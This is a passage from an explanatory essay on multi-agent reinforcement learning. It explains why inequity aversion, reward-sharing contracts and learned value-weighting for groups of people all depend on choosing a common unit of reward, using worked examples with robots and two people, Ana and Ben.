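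Inequity aversion subtracts one agent's total reward from another's, so both must be in the same unit. With self-reference, an agent gets that unit by assuming that an apple is worth as much to others as to itself. If the other agents' reward for an apple is 2, twice its own, the assumption is sensible when a designer chose the 2 arbitrarily, but wrong when those agents really benefit twice as much. Telling these cases apart is the economists' problem of comparing utility between people.

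### Giving away a share of the reward

Contracts can also make agents care about each other. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study agents that commit in advance to give each other fixed shares of their future rewards. They define the *self-interest level* as the largest share of its own rewards that each agent can keep while still finding it best, whatever the others do, to act in the way that maximises the group's welfare. A high level means cooperation is easy to achieve.

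For example, each of two robots can help the other at a cost of 1 to itself and a benefit of 3 to the other. A selfish robot never helps. If both keep a share $s$ of their rewards and give away the rest, helping changes a robot's income by

$$-s + 3(1-s) = 3 - 4s$$

Helping therefore pays as long as each robot keeps less than 75 per cent.

Now suppose somebody multiplies the second robot's rewards by 100. Its preferences haven't changed, but helping now lowers its reward by 100 and raises the first robot's by 3. If welfare is the sum of the rewards, the best outcome is now for only the first robot to help, rather than both.

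A common unit is needed here both for the sum that defines welfare and for the transfer, in which one agent receives whatever another gives up. Both make sense for money, as in Willis and colleagues' example of villagers who profit from logging a shared forest, where one villager can pay another. Two learning agents with separately designed rewards would first need an exchange rate between them.

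### Learning what a society values

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use "value" in its everyday sense, for things like safety or achievement. They assume that people largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. The method therefore learns one reward function per value for the whole society, and a set of weights for each group of like-minded people:

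$$R_{\text{group}} = w_1 R_{\text{safety}} + w_2 R_{\text{achievement}} + \dots$$

The weights add up to 1. The method learns all this from each person's judgments of which of two trajectories is safer, which achieves more, and which they prefer overall. It then assigns people to groups and trains a policy for each group.

They tested the method on simulated people. In a firefighting task with 15 people and five true sets of weights, it found four or five groups and correctly predicted 96.8 per cent of people's overall preferences, compared with 92.2 per cent for an earlier method. In a driving task with 28 people and 14 sets of weights, it found only four to six groups and predicted 90.8 per cent correctly, compared with 89.0 per cent for the earlier method.

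Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that comparing people's value systems requires a shared meaning for each value. But a shared meaning doesn't fix the unit in which each value is measured. Suppose Ana gives safety and achievement weights of 0.5 each, and Ben gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If somebody doubles all the safety rewards, Ana's weight on safety has to fall to 0.33 and Ben's to 0.11 to express the same preferences. So the weights depend partly on an arbitrary choice of unit. In either unit, though, Ana cares four times as much about safety relative to achievement as Ben does.

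The method can group people without choosing a unit of reward, because it measures disagreement by how many pairs of trajectories two people rank differently. Averaging their weights would be riskier, because the result depends on the unit. The average of Ana's and Ben's original weights makes one unit of safety count as much as 0.54 units of achievement. If somebody first multiplies the safety rewards by 100 and adjusts both people's weights to match, the average makes the same amount of safety count as much as 0.62 units of achievement. Neither person has changed their mind, but a policy based on the average might act differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this compromise between groups by giving each group its own policy, which isn't possible when everyone has to share one robot.
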